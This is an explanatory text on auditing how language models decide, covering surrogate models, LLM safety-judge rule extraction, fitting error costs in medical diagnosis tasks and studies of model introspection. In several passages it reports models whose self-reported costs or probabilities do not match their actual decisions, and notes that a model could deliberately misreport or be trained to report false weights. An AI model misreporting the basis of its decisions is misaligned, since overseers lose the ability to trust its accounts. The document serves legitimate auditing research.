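A weighted sum assumes that moving up one level on an attribute always changes a flat's score by the same amount, whatever the starting level and whatever else the flat offers. A cutoff breaks this assumption. Suppose a model ignores the commute up to 45 minutes and rejects anything longer. Going from 20 to 30 minutes then has no effect, but going from 40 to 50 rules the flat out. A single weight per minute averages these effects, so it overstates the commute's importance among flats with short commutes and understates it around the cutoff. Giving each level its own weight largely solves the problem, provided the experiment includes levels on both sides of the cutoff.

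Interactions between attributes are harder to detect. A lift matters on the fifth floor and hardly at all on the ground floor, but a weighted sum gives it the same weight on both. The investigator can add a term for the combination of lift and floor, but has to think of it first or test every combination. The number of pairs alone grows from six with four attributes to 190 with twenty.

Rules applied in order cause a subtler problem. Suppose a model always picks the cheaper flat and breaks ties by commute, then daylight, then quiet. With three levels per attribute, a weighted sum with weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 reproduces every choice, because a one-level advantage in rent outweighs the largest possible disadvantage on everything else, which is 2 × (9 + 3 + 1) = 26. This surrogate has perfect fidelity, yet it wrongly implies that a short enough commute could make up for a higher rent.

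To test whether their weighted sum was too simple, Freedman and Toni fitted two more flexible surrogates to the same choices. The first did not require a difference of two levels to count twice as much as a difference of one. The second estimated a separate probability for each combination of differences across the four attributes, which allows for interactions. Neither raised fidelity by more than 0.2 percentage points, so the weighted sum seems to have been flexible enough for those problems. But all three surrogates use only the differences between the options, so none could have revealed a cutoff between, say, low and medium safety.

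### Growing a tree from the model's answers

A decision tree can express cutoffs, exceptions and order directly. The difficulty is that it uses up data quickly. If an experiment has 200 pairs and each question splits them in half, only 25 are left in each branch after three questions, which is too few to choose a fourth question reliably. But the model is still there to answer more questions. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built an algorithm called Trepan on this idea. It works as follows:

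1. The neural network classifies all the cases it was trained on. From then on, the network's decision counts as the right answer, even where it is wrong.
2. The tree starts as a single leaf that gives every case the same decision. Trepan then looks for the branch where another question could help most. It multiplies the share of cases that reach a branch by the share of those on which tree and network disagree. A branch with 30 percent of the cases and 30 percent disagreement scores 0.09, so it comes before one with 60 percent of the cases and 10 percent disagreement, which scores 0.06.
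3. Trepan gathers at least 1,000 cases for that branch. If the training data has too few, it invents new ones that fit the branch's conditions and has the network classify them.
4. It picks the yes-or-no question that best separates the network's decisions. It then tries to extend this into a condition of the form "at least m of these n", such as at least two of low rent, short commute and good daylight.
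5. For each new branch, it checks whether the network gives nearly all cases the same decision, inventing more cases until the answer is clear. If so, the branch needs no further questions.
6. It repeats this until no branch needs another question or the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 questions in the published experiments.

Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on four tasks. For comparison, they used the standard program C4.5 to grow trees from the training data alone.

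| Task | Fidelity of Trepan's tree | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of Trepan's tree | Accuracy of C4.5's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% |
| DNA promoters | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Votes in Congress | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |

Accuracy, unlike fidelity, is agreement with the correct answer. If the network misdiagnoses a patient, a faithful tree makes the same mistake. Trepan's trees were also small, averaging 10 questions for protein-coding DNA, compared with 155 for C4.5.

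Trepan needs only the network's answers, so in principle an investigator can use it on a commercial language model without access to the activations. Craven and Shavlik worked with networks that had at most 40 units in their single hidden layer and gave the same answer every time. A language model may answer the same invented case differently each time, so the investigator may need to collect several answers to each one.

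The invented cases can be unrealistic because Trepan draws the value of each attribute separately from its distribution in the training data. It can, for example, combine a low rent with a large, bright flat in the city centre. If such flats hardly exist, part of the tree may describe how the model handles cases that users will almost never send.

### Rules for models that judge text

With flats, the investigator already knows the attributes. But many companies use language models as judges that read free text and decide, for example, whether a request is harmful, and the investigator then has to find the criteria too. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) uses one method, CLoVE, to explain single decisions and another, GloVE, to combine the explanations into a set of rules.

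In one example, a cook asks how to cut the heads off some fish, and the judge wrongly classifies the request as harmful. CLoVE has a second language model suggest reasons for both verdicts, such as distressing imagery for "harmful" and a culinary context for "harmless". A program called LIME then estimates which words influenced the judge's decision, and CLoVE keeps only the reasons that those words support. The resulting explanation has the form "harmful because of distressing imagery, despite the culinary context".

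GloVE starts with many such explanations and groups similar reasons. A language model proposes several labels for each group, and another program estimates the probability that each reason implies each label. GloVE keeps the label that covers the most reasons, merges those reasons into it, and repeats this until a short list of rules is left. One resulting rule may be that a request is harmful if it involves violence, despite a fictional setting.

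The researchers recovered rules for two judges, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, on seven collections of test prompts. The rules' fidelity ranged from 71 to 98 percent for Granite Guardian and from 57 to 97 percent for LlamaGuard. An older method, GELPE, builds its tree from individual words. GloVE's fidelity equaled or exceeded GELPE's on every collection for Granite Guardian, but GELPE's was higher on five of the seven for LlamaGuard, sometimes by only two points.

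Rules that looked good on paper did not help people much in predicting the judge's verdicts. Eighteen employees of the researchers' own organisation saw either GloVE's rules or GELPE's and predicted the verdict on ten prompts. They were right 60 percent of the time with GloVE's rules and 58 percent with GELPE's, a difference that could easily be chance. The rules may have helped so little partly because a person using a rule about "fictional settings" must first judge whether the text has one.

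### Imitating a model or using its knowledge

Some methods look like surrogate models but use information from a language model to build a classifier meant to give correct answers, whether or not the language model would have given the same ones.

In *IDEA*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first ask the language model to describe 20 situations that would lead to a given outcome, such as approving a loan. The model then extracts yes-or-no factors, such as stable employment, from these descriptions. Next, the researchers ask it how probable the outcome is for each combination of factors, or for 256 random combinations if there are more than 256. The model answers in words, on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", because the researchers regard its numerical estimates as less reliable.

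Fitting a weighted sum to these answers requires knowing what number "likely" stands for, and working that out requires the weights. The program therefore estimates both in repeated rounds, a procedure called *expectation–maximisation*. Suppose the current weights give a combination a probability of 0.80, the model called it "likely", and "likely" currently stands for 0.70. If the two numbers count equally, the program uses 0.75 as its target. It then adjusts the weights and the meanings of the words to fit all the targets, and starts the next round.

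The formula also has an interaction term for each pair of factors, with a penalty that pushes unneeded terms to zero. With Qwen-3-32B as the language model, IDEA averaged 78.6 percent accuracy across five datasets with the interaction terms and 71.0 percent without them.

The same language model reached 73.2 percent accuracy when the researchers asked it directly for a probability. IDEA scored 5.4 points higher, which makes it more useful for getting correct answers but also shows that it does not reproduce the model's direct answers. Two systems whose accuracy differs by 5.4 points must disagree in at least 5.4 percent of cases.

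He and colleagues also let users edit the fitted formula. If a bank sets the weight of credit history to zero and removes its interactions, credit history no longer affects the formula's result. Editing the formula does not change the language model, so this guarantee covers only decisions that the bank makes with the formula.

Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Trees*, move further from imitation. Their method, LLMT, prompts a language model for rules, such as whether a patient is at least 20 years old, based on the names and types of the attributes. A few cases with known correct answers then determine where each rule goes in a decision tree. Finally, the language model reviews each path through the tree and can overrule its decision if confident enough. With two known cases per class, the trees averaged 75.3 percent accuracy on eight datasets, compared with 70.1 percent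 for the alternative with the highest average. Qiu and colleagues judge the trees by their accuracy, so their results don't show whether the language model would sort the same cases in the same way.

An investigator could adapt either method to recover a decision structure by fitting IDEA's formula to the decisions that users actually receive or by replacing the correct answers in LLMT with the language model's own decisions. In both cases, the test would have to measure fidelity.

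### Testing the surrogate

Comparing fidelity with a simple baseline matters most when one decision is much more common than the other. If a model approves 90 percent of loan applications, the rule "approve everyone" has a fidelity of 90 percent but reveals nothing about the criteria. Gajcin and colleagues found, for example, that GloVE and GELPE each agreed with LlamaGuard on 73 percent of the prompts in a collection called BeaverTails. But the F1 score, which is high only if a rule finds most of the harmful prompts without many false alarms, was 0.70 for GloVE and 0.16 for GELPE. So most of GELPE's agreement came from prompts that were easy to call harmless.

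Collections made up almost entirely of harmful requests, such as SimpleSafetyTests, have the opposite problem. A rule that calls everything harmful would do very well on them, so GloVE's fidelity of 95 and 97 percent there is less impressive than it looks. Its results on mixed collections, where fidelity is mostly between 57 and 84 percent, are more informative.

In a balanced experiment with pairs, always predicting option A is right about half the time, so the investigator needs a stronger baseline. In Freedman and Toni's study, picking the option that was better on more attributes predicted 63.4 percent of the choices, and adding up the levels with equal weights predicted 69.2 percent. The fitted weights predicted 80.4 percent, so estimating how much each attribute counts added about 11 points. Their fidelity ranged from 64.6 percent for the reasoning version of Ministral-3-14B on software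 to 89.0 percent for GPT-5-mini on policy. The baselines are averages over all the models, so it is unclear whether the fitted weights beat equal weights for the least predictable ones.

The investigator should also report a confidence interval. On 200 independent pairs, a fidelity of 85 percent has a margin of about plus or minus five percentage points. Treating repeated answers to the same pair as independent makes the interval too narrow. In an additional experiment, Freedman and Toni had GPT-5-mini choose between plans for protecting a hospital from cyberattacks. The surrogate matched 84.7 percent of 1,200 answers, with an interval from 82.5 to 86.6 percent, but those answers came from only 100 problems. When the researchers took the most common answer to each problem and calculated the interval by resampling whole problems, it ran from 82 to 95 percent.

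Weights and willingness to pay also need intervals, which the investigator can get by resampling the pairs and refitting the surrogate each time. If the interval for the price weight includes zero, willingness to pay could be almost any amount, and it's better not to report it.

Changing the test cases can show whether the weights correspond to real influences on the model's choices. In three settings, Freedman and Toni set one attribute at a time to medium for both options, so it could not favour either. In general, the larger an attribute's weight, the more choices this changed. For Qwen3-14B in the policy setting, effectiveness had the largest weight, and setting it to medium changed 46 percent of the choices.

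A surrogate can have high average fidelity and still fail on unusual cases, because there are too few of them to affect the average much. The investigator should therefore build a separate test set of such cases, such as flats with extreme rents, flats just on either side of a suspected cutoff, pairs on which two good surrogates disagree, and listings in the messy wording of real users.

Gajcin and colleagues' results show how a surrogate can diverge from the model in this way. They had a language model add unrelated text before and after some of the test prompts. On one collection, OpenAIMod, this reduced Granite Guardian's accuracy by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of GloVE's rules rose by 4. The rules and the judge had been about equally accurate on the original collection, so they must have disagreed on roughly a third of the altered prompts. This is a failure if the goal is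 to recover the judge's decision structure, although the researchers count it as a strength of the rules, and it would be one in a content filter.

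## Separating what the model believes from how it weighs errors

A listing gives a model choosing between flats the rent and travel time of each, but a patient's record may not show whether the patient is ill. A model that recommends treatment may assign a high probability to illness, or it may assign a low probability but count a missed case as far worse than a needless treatment.

### Why choices alone are ambiguous

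Suppose a model can only treat or not treat, and picks whichever has the lower expected harm. Model A weights a missed illness and a needless treatment equally, so it treats when the probability of illness is above 50 percent. Model B weights a missed illness four times as heavily as a needless treatment, so it treats above 20 percent. The probabilities below are invented.

| Patient | Probability of illness, model A | Probability of illness, model B | Decision of both models |
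|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 10% | Don't treat |
| 2 | 41% | 15% | Don't treat |
| 3 | 57% | 25% | Treat |
| 4 | 80% | 50% | Treat |

The odds of illness are the probability that the patient is ill divided by the probability that the patient is healthy. For every patient in the table, model A's odds are four times model B's, which exactly offsets the difference in how the models weigh the errors. As long as that holds for further patients, the models will make the same decision about each of them, so a larger choice experiment won't distinguish them. But if both models treat too many healthy people, model A may need better medical information, while model B may need different priorities.

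Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, propose asking the model for its probability estimates. They show it a patient and ask how probable the illness is, then show it the same patient in a fresh context and ask for a decision. They then calculate which weighting of errors would best explain the decisions, given the stated probabilities. Economists call preferences inferred from choices *revealed preferences*.

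### From probabilities to costs

In their experiments, the model can diagnose the patient as ill, diagnose the patient as not ill, or defer the decision. If p is the probability of illness, the expected costs are:

- "ill": (1 − p) × cost of a false positive
- "not ill": p × cost of a false negative
- deferring: a fixed cost, whatever the patient's condition

Suppose a false positive has a loss of 1, a false negative 4 and a deferral 0.5, and the model believes the patient is ill with probability p. Answering "not ill" has an expected loss of 4p, which is lower than the loss from deferring when p is below 0.125. Answering "ill" has an expected loss of 1 − p, which is lower than the loss from deferring when p is above 0.5. Between those values, the model should defer. If deferring had a loss above 0.8, it would never be the best option, because one of the two diagnoses always has an expected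 loss of 0.8 or less.

A real model won't follow these thresholds perfectly. The researchers therefore turn the costs into choice probabilities with a formula called *softmax*, which extends the logistic model for two flats to three or more options:

P(action) = exp(−cost of action / β) / sum of exp(−cost / β) over all actions

The number β sets how much chance enters the choice. With β = 1 and a probability of illness of 0.3, the example gives:

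| Action | Expected cost | exp(−cost) | Probability of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ill" | 0.7 | 0.497 | 35% |
| "Not ill" | 1.2 | 0.301 | 21% |
| Defer | 0.5 | 0.607 | 43% |

Deferring is the cheapest action, but the formula expects it less than half the time because the costs are close together.

A fitting program recovers the costs by searching for the three values that make the observed decisions most probable under this calculation. It needs patients with a range of stated probabilities. If every patient had a stated probability of 0.3, the shares of the three actions would give only two equations for three unknown costs.

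Even with varied patients, the program can only recover ratios between costs. If all three costs and β double, every fraction in the formula stays the same, and so do the choice probabilities. Costs of 1, 4 and 0.5 with β = 1 therefore fit any set of decisions as well as costs of 2, 8 and 1 with β = 2. The researchers fix β at 1 and report two ratios, the cost of a false negative and the cost of a deferral, each divided by the cost of a false positive. In the example these are 4 and 0.5, which are enough to work out both thresholds.

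All of this assumes that the model roughly minimises expected cost. Wilder, one of the researchers, argues in the post *do llms have beliefs* that attributing beliefs to a model requires some such standard of rationality, because without one nothing connects a belief to a choice.

### Fitted costs and self-reported costs

Yamin and colleagues applied the method to four diagnostic questions: whether an adult has structural heart disease, whether an adult has diabetes or prediabetes, whether a child has a fever, and whether a crying infant has colic. The heart cases came from hospital records and the diabetes cases from a US health survey. For the two children's conditions, clinicians had specified how symptoms and diagnoses depend on one another. The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama-4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two settings, with minimal reasoning before the answer and with a lot.

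They also asked each model for the relative costs of the three outcomes, once for the condition in general and once for individual patients. They then calculated how often the cheapest action, according to a given set of costs and the stated probability, was the one the model had chosen:

| Model | Fitted costs | Self-reported costs, general | Self-reported costs, per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Minimal | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% |
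| GPT-5 High | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% |

The models' self-reports generally exaggerated the cost of a false negative relative to a false positive, compared with the fitted costs. Yamin and colleagues conclude that self-reported costs do not reliably describe the rule behind the decisions.

The researchers fitted the costs and calculated these percentages on the same decisions, and they describe no cases held back for testing, so how well the fitted costs would predict decisions about new patients is unknown. Using the same decisions also favours the fitted costs over the self-reported ones, which were not adjusted to match them. This advantage is probably small, because only three costs were fitted. It could hardly explain GPT-5 Minimal's gap of 58 points, but it could account for Llama's gap of 0.9 points between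 fitted and per-patient costs.

Llama's result also depends on one condition, diabetes, the only one for which its per-patient self-reports matched fewer decisions than the fitted costs did. The self-reports matched more for heart disease (68.0 against 49.5 percent), fever and crying. GPT-5 High's self-reports also matched more decisions than its fitted costs for crying. Self-reports can do better even on the decisions used for fitting because the program maximises the probability of the decisions, not the number it matches. When choices are noisy, maximising one may not maximise the other.

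Near-constant answers are a bigger problem for the interpretation. In some tests, the models deferred almost every time, so the fitted cost of deferring was close to zero. The rule "always defer" would match nearly every decision in those tests without using the probabilities, but the published tables don't include it as a baseline. For GPT-5 Minimal on diabetes, the fitted costs matched 98.6 percent of decisions and the general self-reported costs matched none, which near-constant deferral could produce. Without diabetes, the model's averages are 76.7 percent for the fitted costs and 32.3 percent for the self-reported ones, so most of the gap remains.

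Because the model almost always defers, its choices also provide little evidence about how it weighs the two kinds of misdiagnosis. The researchers first asked the model whether it could make a decision, and then what it would decide if it had to. They counted "no" to the first question as a deferral. An investigator could use the answers to the second question to estimate separately how heavily the model weighs false negatives relative to false positives. It would also help to offer deferral as an explicit action, such as ordering another test, because a model that answers "no" to "Can you make a decision?" may only be expressing uncertainty.

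The wording of the self-report question also matters, because the researchers asked what the costs "should be". The general version asked this as part of designing a clinical decision support system. A model could answer with a medical norm, much as GPT-3.5 gave a norm when asked about gender in immigration decisions. The mismatch shows that the costs a model recommends are a poor guide to its decisions, but it doesn't show how accurately the model would report the costs that guided a decision it had just made.

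### Putting a probability or costs in the prompt

If a model already acts on the probability it states, adding that number to the decision prompt should change little. But decisions changed a lot when the researchers supplied either the model's own earlier estimate or a reference probability calculated from the data. The models deferred less, and the fitted penalty for deferring rose. When refitted to these new decisions, the penalties matched 100 percent of them for GPT-5 High with its own estimate, and between 85.0 and 94.5 percent for the other three.

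Yamin and colleagues infer that a model's decisions depend on whether the prompt makes the uncertainty explicit. But some of the shift may come from models copying the sample answer that ended each prompt to show the required format. To the question of whether the model could decide, the sample answered "No" in the basic prompt and "Yes" in the versions with a probability. Using the same sample throughout, or alternating "Yes" and "No", would settle whether copying contributed.

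The researchers also told the models what costs to assign to a false positive, a false negative and a deferral, then collected new decisions and refitted the costs. The ratios usually moved towards the prescribed values, but some stopped short, some overshot and some moved the wrong way. The ratio between false negatives and false positives moved the wrong way more often than the cost of deferring did. GPT-5 High was the most likely to land near the target, GPT-5 Minimal to fall short and Llama to overshoot. DeepSeek moved the wrong way most often. A hospital that writes its priorities into the prompt therefore can't assume that the model will apply them. The sample answer also changed to "Yes" in these prompts, which may explain part of the movement in deferral.

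These experiments allowed a test that comes closer to predicting new decisions. The researchers simulated a decision maker that kept the model's stated probabilities but used the prescribed error penalties instead of the fitted ones, and calculated how much this would reduce the total penalty for its errors. The predicted reductions correlated at 0.56 with the actual ones. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers used penalties refitted to the prompted decisions, but those penalties had been fitted to the same decisions they were used to explain.

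The same approach failed when the prompt supplied probabilities. Replacing the stated probabilities with the reference ones while keeping the fitted costs produced predictions whose correlation with the actual reductions was −0.26. Letting the costs change too raised the correlation to 0.75. A prompt meant to correct only the model's belief apparently also changed how it weighed deferral against error. Costs estimated without a probability in the prompt should therefore not be used for a system that supplies one.

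### Does the model act on the probability it states?

The method assumes that the model bases its decision on the probability it states. A model might say 20 percent because medical texts give such figures, but decide on the basis of something else. If the odds it acts on are always twice the odds it states, its choices between two diagnoses will make it seem to weigh false negatives, relative to false positives, twice as heavily as it does. Researchers then can't separate what the model believes from how it weighs errors, which is the same problem they had with models A and B.

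Yamin and colleagues checked how much their cost estimates depend on the stated probabilities:

- They added random errors that changed the probabilities by about 10 percent on average. In the basic condition, the median cost ratios changed by at most 1 to 2.5 percent.
- They asked for each probability five times and used the average. The median change was under 2 percent.
- They asked for the probability with the costs of errors already in the prompt, then re-estimated the costs behind the decisions made under the same instructions. The ratio of false negatives to false positives typically changed by 0.12 to 0.20 for three of the models and by 0.59 for Llama.

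Random errors largely cancel out over many patients, so the first two results are reassuring about noise. They don't rule out a consistent distortion, because the average of five estimates that are all too low is still too low. The third test varies the question but compares stated probabilities only with each other. When a model defers almost every time, the fitted cost of deferring will be low whatever the probabilities are, so a stable fitted cost is weak evidence in that case.

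A more direct test compares the model's stated probabilities with its decisions. Suppose the model gives each of 100 patients a 30 percent probability of being ill. If the ones it diagnoses as ill turn out to be ill much more often than the ones it diagnoses as healthy, its decisions must have drawn on information missing from the stated probability. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues ran this test on the same four conditions and four models, with 200 cases per condition and five repetitions. All 16 combinations of model and condition failed.

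The failures were mostly modest. When the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the model's stated probability, adding its decision reduced the squared error by an average of 15 percent for Llama and 5 to 6 percent for the other models. Averaged across models, the reduction was 16 percent for heart disease but only 2 percent for fever. Adjusting the stated probabilities to match actual rates of illness did not eliminate the failures.

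The researchers also tested whether higher stated probabilities went with decisions better suited to an ill patient. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. Six others showed neither a reliable increase nor a clear violation of this pattern, and one, Llama on fever, violated it. So the stated probabilities contain information about the decisions, but they leave out some of what the models use.

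Passing both tests would not prove that a model acts on its stated probability. Yamin and colleagues describe a pass as closer to "failing to falsify" the report than to proving it, and note that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport deliberately. A model with the constant distortion in the example above would also pass both tests, because its stated number contains the same information and still rises and falls with its decisions. The fitted cost ratio would nevertheless be wrong by a factor of two.

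Consistency among the probabilities is not enough to identify a belief either, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) also argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. One consistency rule is that the probability of illness for a patient of unknown age should equal the average of the probabilities at each possible age, weighted by how likely each age is. The models usually violated this kind of rule by more than a statistical model trained on the reference probabilities did, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on these consistency tests.

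### Newer evidence from held-out decisions

Evidence from other tasks is more favourable. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models decided whether to take on contracts they might fail to complete. Their decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported, assuming only that they preferred more profit to less.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested stated probabilities against held-out decisions. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game with hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 questions. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. A statistical model then inferred a single number for each case to represent the belief behind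 all the answers.

For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90 percent of the above-chance predictive performance that the researchers could get from all the other answers combined. For weaker models, the share was considerably lower. The researchers measured performance by how well the predictions ranked the cases, so the result shows that the stated probabilities put cases in nearly the right order. It doesn't show that the probabilities are on the right scale, because the inferred belief takes its scale from them.

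Another part of the study does provide evidence about scale, because the prompts fixed the costs. If a false negative costs four times as much as a false positive, a model should act once the probability reaches 20 percent. Smolin and Wilder gave the same instruction in three forms: as a threshold of 20 percent, as a cost ratio of four to one, and as a bet that wins four points or loses one. They repeated this for thresholds of 5, 10 and 33.3 percent, and estimated the stated probability at which each model switched.

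Of the three models with plotted thresholds, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed values, and the form of the instruction made little difference. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B were further off, and models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the equivalent decision. When a model switches at the wrong point, the error could be in its stated probability or in its use of the costs. Switching at the right point across several cost ratios and forms of instruction is decent evidence that the model acts on something close to the probability it states, because the two errors would otherwise have to cancel out every time. This holds at least when the prompt spells out the stakes, but the model may handle an ordinary request with no costs or thresholds differently.

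GPT-5.6 Terra is newer than any model in the study of fitted costs, so its results can't show that the cost ratios estimated for GPT-5 or Llama are accurate. Before trusting the costs fitted to a model's ordinary decisions, an investigator can run the same check on that model by prescribing a few cost ratios and seeing where its decisions switch.

Asking for the probability and the decision in separate contexts is also a problem, because a model that reasons before answering may reason differently the second time. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. Roughly half of the variation in the probabilities for the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

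The model's decision may rest on a different estimate from the one it reported. In a further experiment, the researchers had the model reason once, then used that reasoning when asking separately for the probability and each decision. This generally improved the predictions, sometimes substantially. The reasoning prompt did not ask for a numerical probability, so the model had no figure to repeat.

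## Checking the model's account against its choices

An investigator who has estimated a model's attribute weights from its choices can also ask the model for those weights and compare the two sets. If they match, a short interview might replace hundreds of choices in similar domains. But a match alone is weak evidence that the model has information about how it decides, because nearly any language model would tell a tenant that rent matters more than daylight and choose accordingly, with or without such information.

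### Running the comparison

The comparison takes four steps:

1. Estimate the weights with a choice experiment and check the surrogate's fidelity on new pairs. If the surrogate can't predict the choices, a mismatch with the self-report means nothing.
2. In a fresh context, ask the model for a weight for each attribute on a fixed scale, and state the levels. Nobody can say how much rent matters without knowing whether the rents differ by €50 or €500. Repeat the question and average the answers.
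3. Calculate how closely the reported weights follow the estimated ones. For a single decision, ask which attribute decided it, and compare the answer with the attribute that contributes most in the surrogate.
4. Put the same question to a source with general knowledge but no information about this model's choices, such as a different model. Its answers show how far common sense alone would get.

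In the invented example below, two models report their weights for flats. The last row is another model's guess at what any tenant would want.

| | Rent | Travel time | Daylight | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, estimated | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary model, reported | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Unusual model, estimated | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Unusual model, reported | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
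| Common-sense guess | 45 | 30 | 15 | 10 |

Both models' self-reports correlate at 0.99 with their estimated weights. But the common-sense guess correlates even more closely with the ordinary model's weights, so that model's report provides no evidence of self-knowledge. For the unusual model, the guess correlates at −0.38, so the report must contain information about that particular model. With only four attributes, a high correlation can also be luck, so a real test needs many attributes or many domains.

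Even a correlation of 0.99 between reported and estimated weights doesn't guarantee the same decisions. Suppose a flat is one level better than its rival on travel time and two levels worse on daylight. It scores 0.2 higher than its rival under the ordinary model's estimated weights (0.8 − 2 × 0.3), but 10 lower under that model's reported weights (30 − 2 × 20). An investigator who wants to rely on the report should therefore build a surrogate from the reported weights and measure its fidelity too.

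### Weights that common sense cannot guess

Plunkett and colleagues gave each of their 100 invented characters random weights from −100 to 100, then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character. They then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and estimated the weights behind those choices. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked.

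To get the self-reports, the researchers asked each model ten times per character to consider another decision and report only the weights, not its choice. They compared the average answers with the weights estimated from the model's choices, not with the random weights they had tried to train into it. A model that had failed to learn a character's dislike of daylight would therefore get credit for reporting the weight it actually used.

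The control is necessary even with random weights, because some of a model's original preference for bright flats might survive the training, and a report based on common sense would match whatever survived. The near-zero correlations for the original models show that such matches explain very little of the result.

| What the models reported | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
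| Random weights, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random weights, after further training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reported weights account for about 29 percent of the variation in the estimated ones. The true agreement may be somewhat better, because 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights.

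For the third row of the table, the researchers trained the models to report the weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The training used the random weights as the correct answers. If it had used the weights the models actually learned, the models might have improved just by learning to report their leftover common-sense preferences.

The last two rows matter most for anyone investigating a commercial model, because no one has assigned such a model random weights. In these rows, the models made choices for 100 characters who had not appeared in the training, such as choosing between two cereals for Jean Valjean. Training on reports about the old characters improved the reports about the new ones.

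But common sense could again explain this. What a model has learned from text about Jean Valjean could shape both its choice of cereal and its account of that choice. Training might have improved the model's access to its own weights, or taught it to express what it had learned about such characters on a scale from −100 to 100. A different model's guesses about the same characters would help separate these explanations, but the researchers describe no such control for the untrained preferences.

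### Does an accurate report require introspection?

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that their models introspected in the everyday sense of looking inward. Training on choices may have changed both how a model chooses for a character and how it describes that character's priorities. The model could then give the right weights without using any information about its own decision process.

The same doubt applies to the earlier experiment in *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025), which gave Plunkett and colleagues the idea for their method. They report that Betley's team trained models on examples of behaviour such as risky choices, and that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking without any examples in the prompt. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reports that other models in the experiment, trained to write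 insecure code, gave descriptions such as "The code I write is insecure". Training on risky choices may simply have made "risk-seeking" a more likely self-description.

An accurate report is useful to an investigator whether the model inspected its decision process or repeated a learned description. But if further training or a new instruction from the company that runs the system changes the model's choices, a report based on inspection should change too, while a learned description might stay the same and become false. A developer could also train a model to report the wrong weights.

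Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, proposed a stricter test. They count a model as introspecting if it correctly reports a fact about itself that a second, stronger model would not report even with access to the first model's training data. In practice, they gave the second model many examples of the first one's behaviour.

Researchers asked models to predict, without writing out any reasoning, what their own answers would be like, such as whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be even or whether they would favour the option that makes more money. At first the models did about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer. After training on 30,000 such questions with the correct answers, GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of questions rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

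Next, the researchers trained GPT-4o to predict the answers of Llama 70B. They gave it as many examples of Llama's behaviour as Llama had received in its own training. Llama still predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* objects that such an advantage may come from inherent differences between the two models. GPT-4o might be bad at imitating Llama's behaviour for reasons unrelated to introspection. Another of Binder's experiments partly answers this objection. The researchers trained a model further to change its behaviour, without giving it any new facts about itself, and its predictions followed the new behaviour. The experiment compares one model's predictions with its own old and new behaviour, so differences between models matter less.

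Even if the result is introspection, it may be limited. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model asked to predict a feature of its answer may compute the answer internally and report that feature. A model could then predict that it would recommend flat A without having any information about whether rent or travel time made the difference. The method also failed when the models had to predict features of long outputs, such as a story.

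Researchers still disagree about how far models can introspect. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites work ranging from Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* to *Can LLMs Introspect? A Reality Check*, by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel.

### Naming the attribute that decided

Freedman and Toni asked each model for only its choice and the most important attribute, not a full set of weights. The answer was a single line, such as "A. Safety." They tested the four model families with and without reasoning before the answer, for a total of eight settings.

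The surrogate's decisive attribute is the one that contributes most to its predicted option. If a flat is one level cheaper and two levels brighter than the alternative, and the weights are 1.2 for rent and 0.3 for daylight, rent contributes 1.2 and daylight 0.6, so rent is decisive.

The 61.0 percent agreement on the decisive attribute is lower than the 80.4 percent agreement on choices partly because it includes cases where the surrogate predicted the wrong option. In those cases, the surrogate's decisive attribute favours the option the model rejected, so a model that names an advantage of the option it chose can't match it. If none of the matches came from those cases, the agreement in the remaining cases was 61.0 / 80.4, or about 76 percent.

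However, matches are easy to get. In many pairs, the chosen option is better on only one attribute, and any sensible answer will name that one. Across all the pairs the design allows, a model that named one of its chosen option's advantages at random would match the decisive attribute 59 percent of the time if it always chose the option with more advantages, and 77 percent if the number of advantages had no effect on its choices. The tested models' choices fell between these two cases, so their average match rate of at most 76 percent is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

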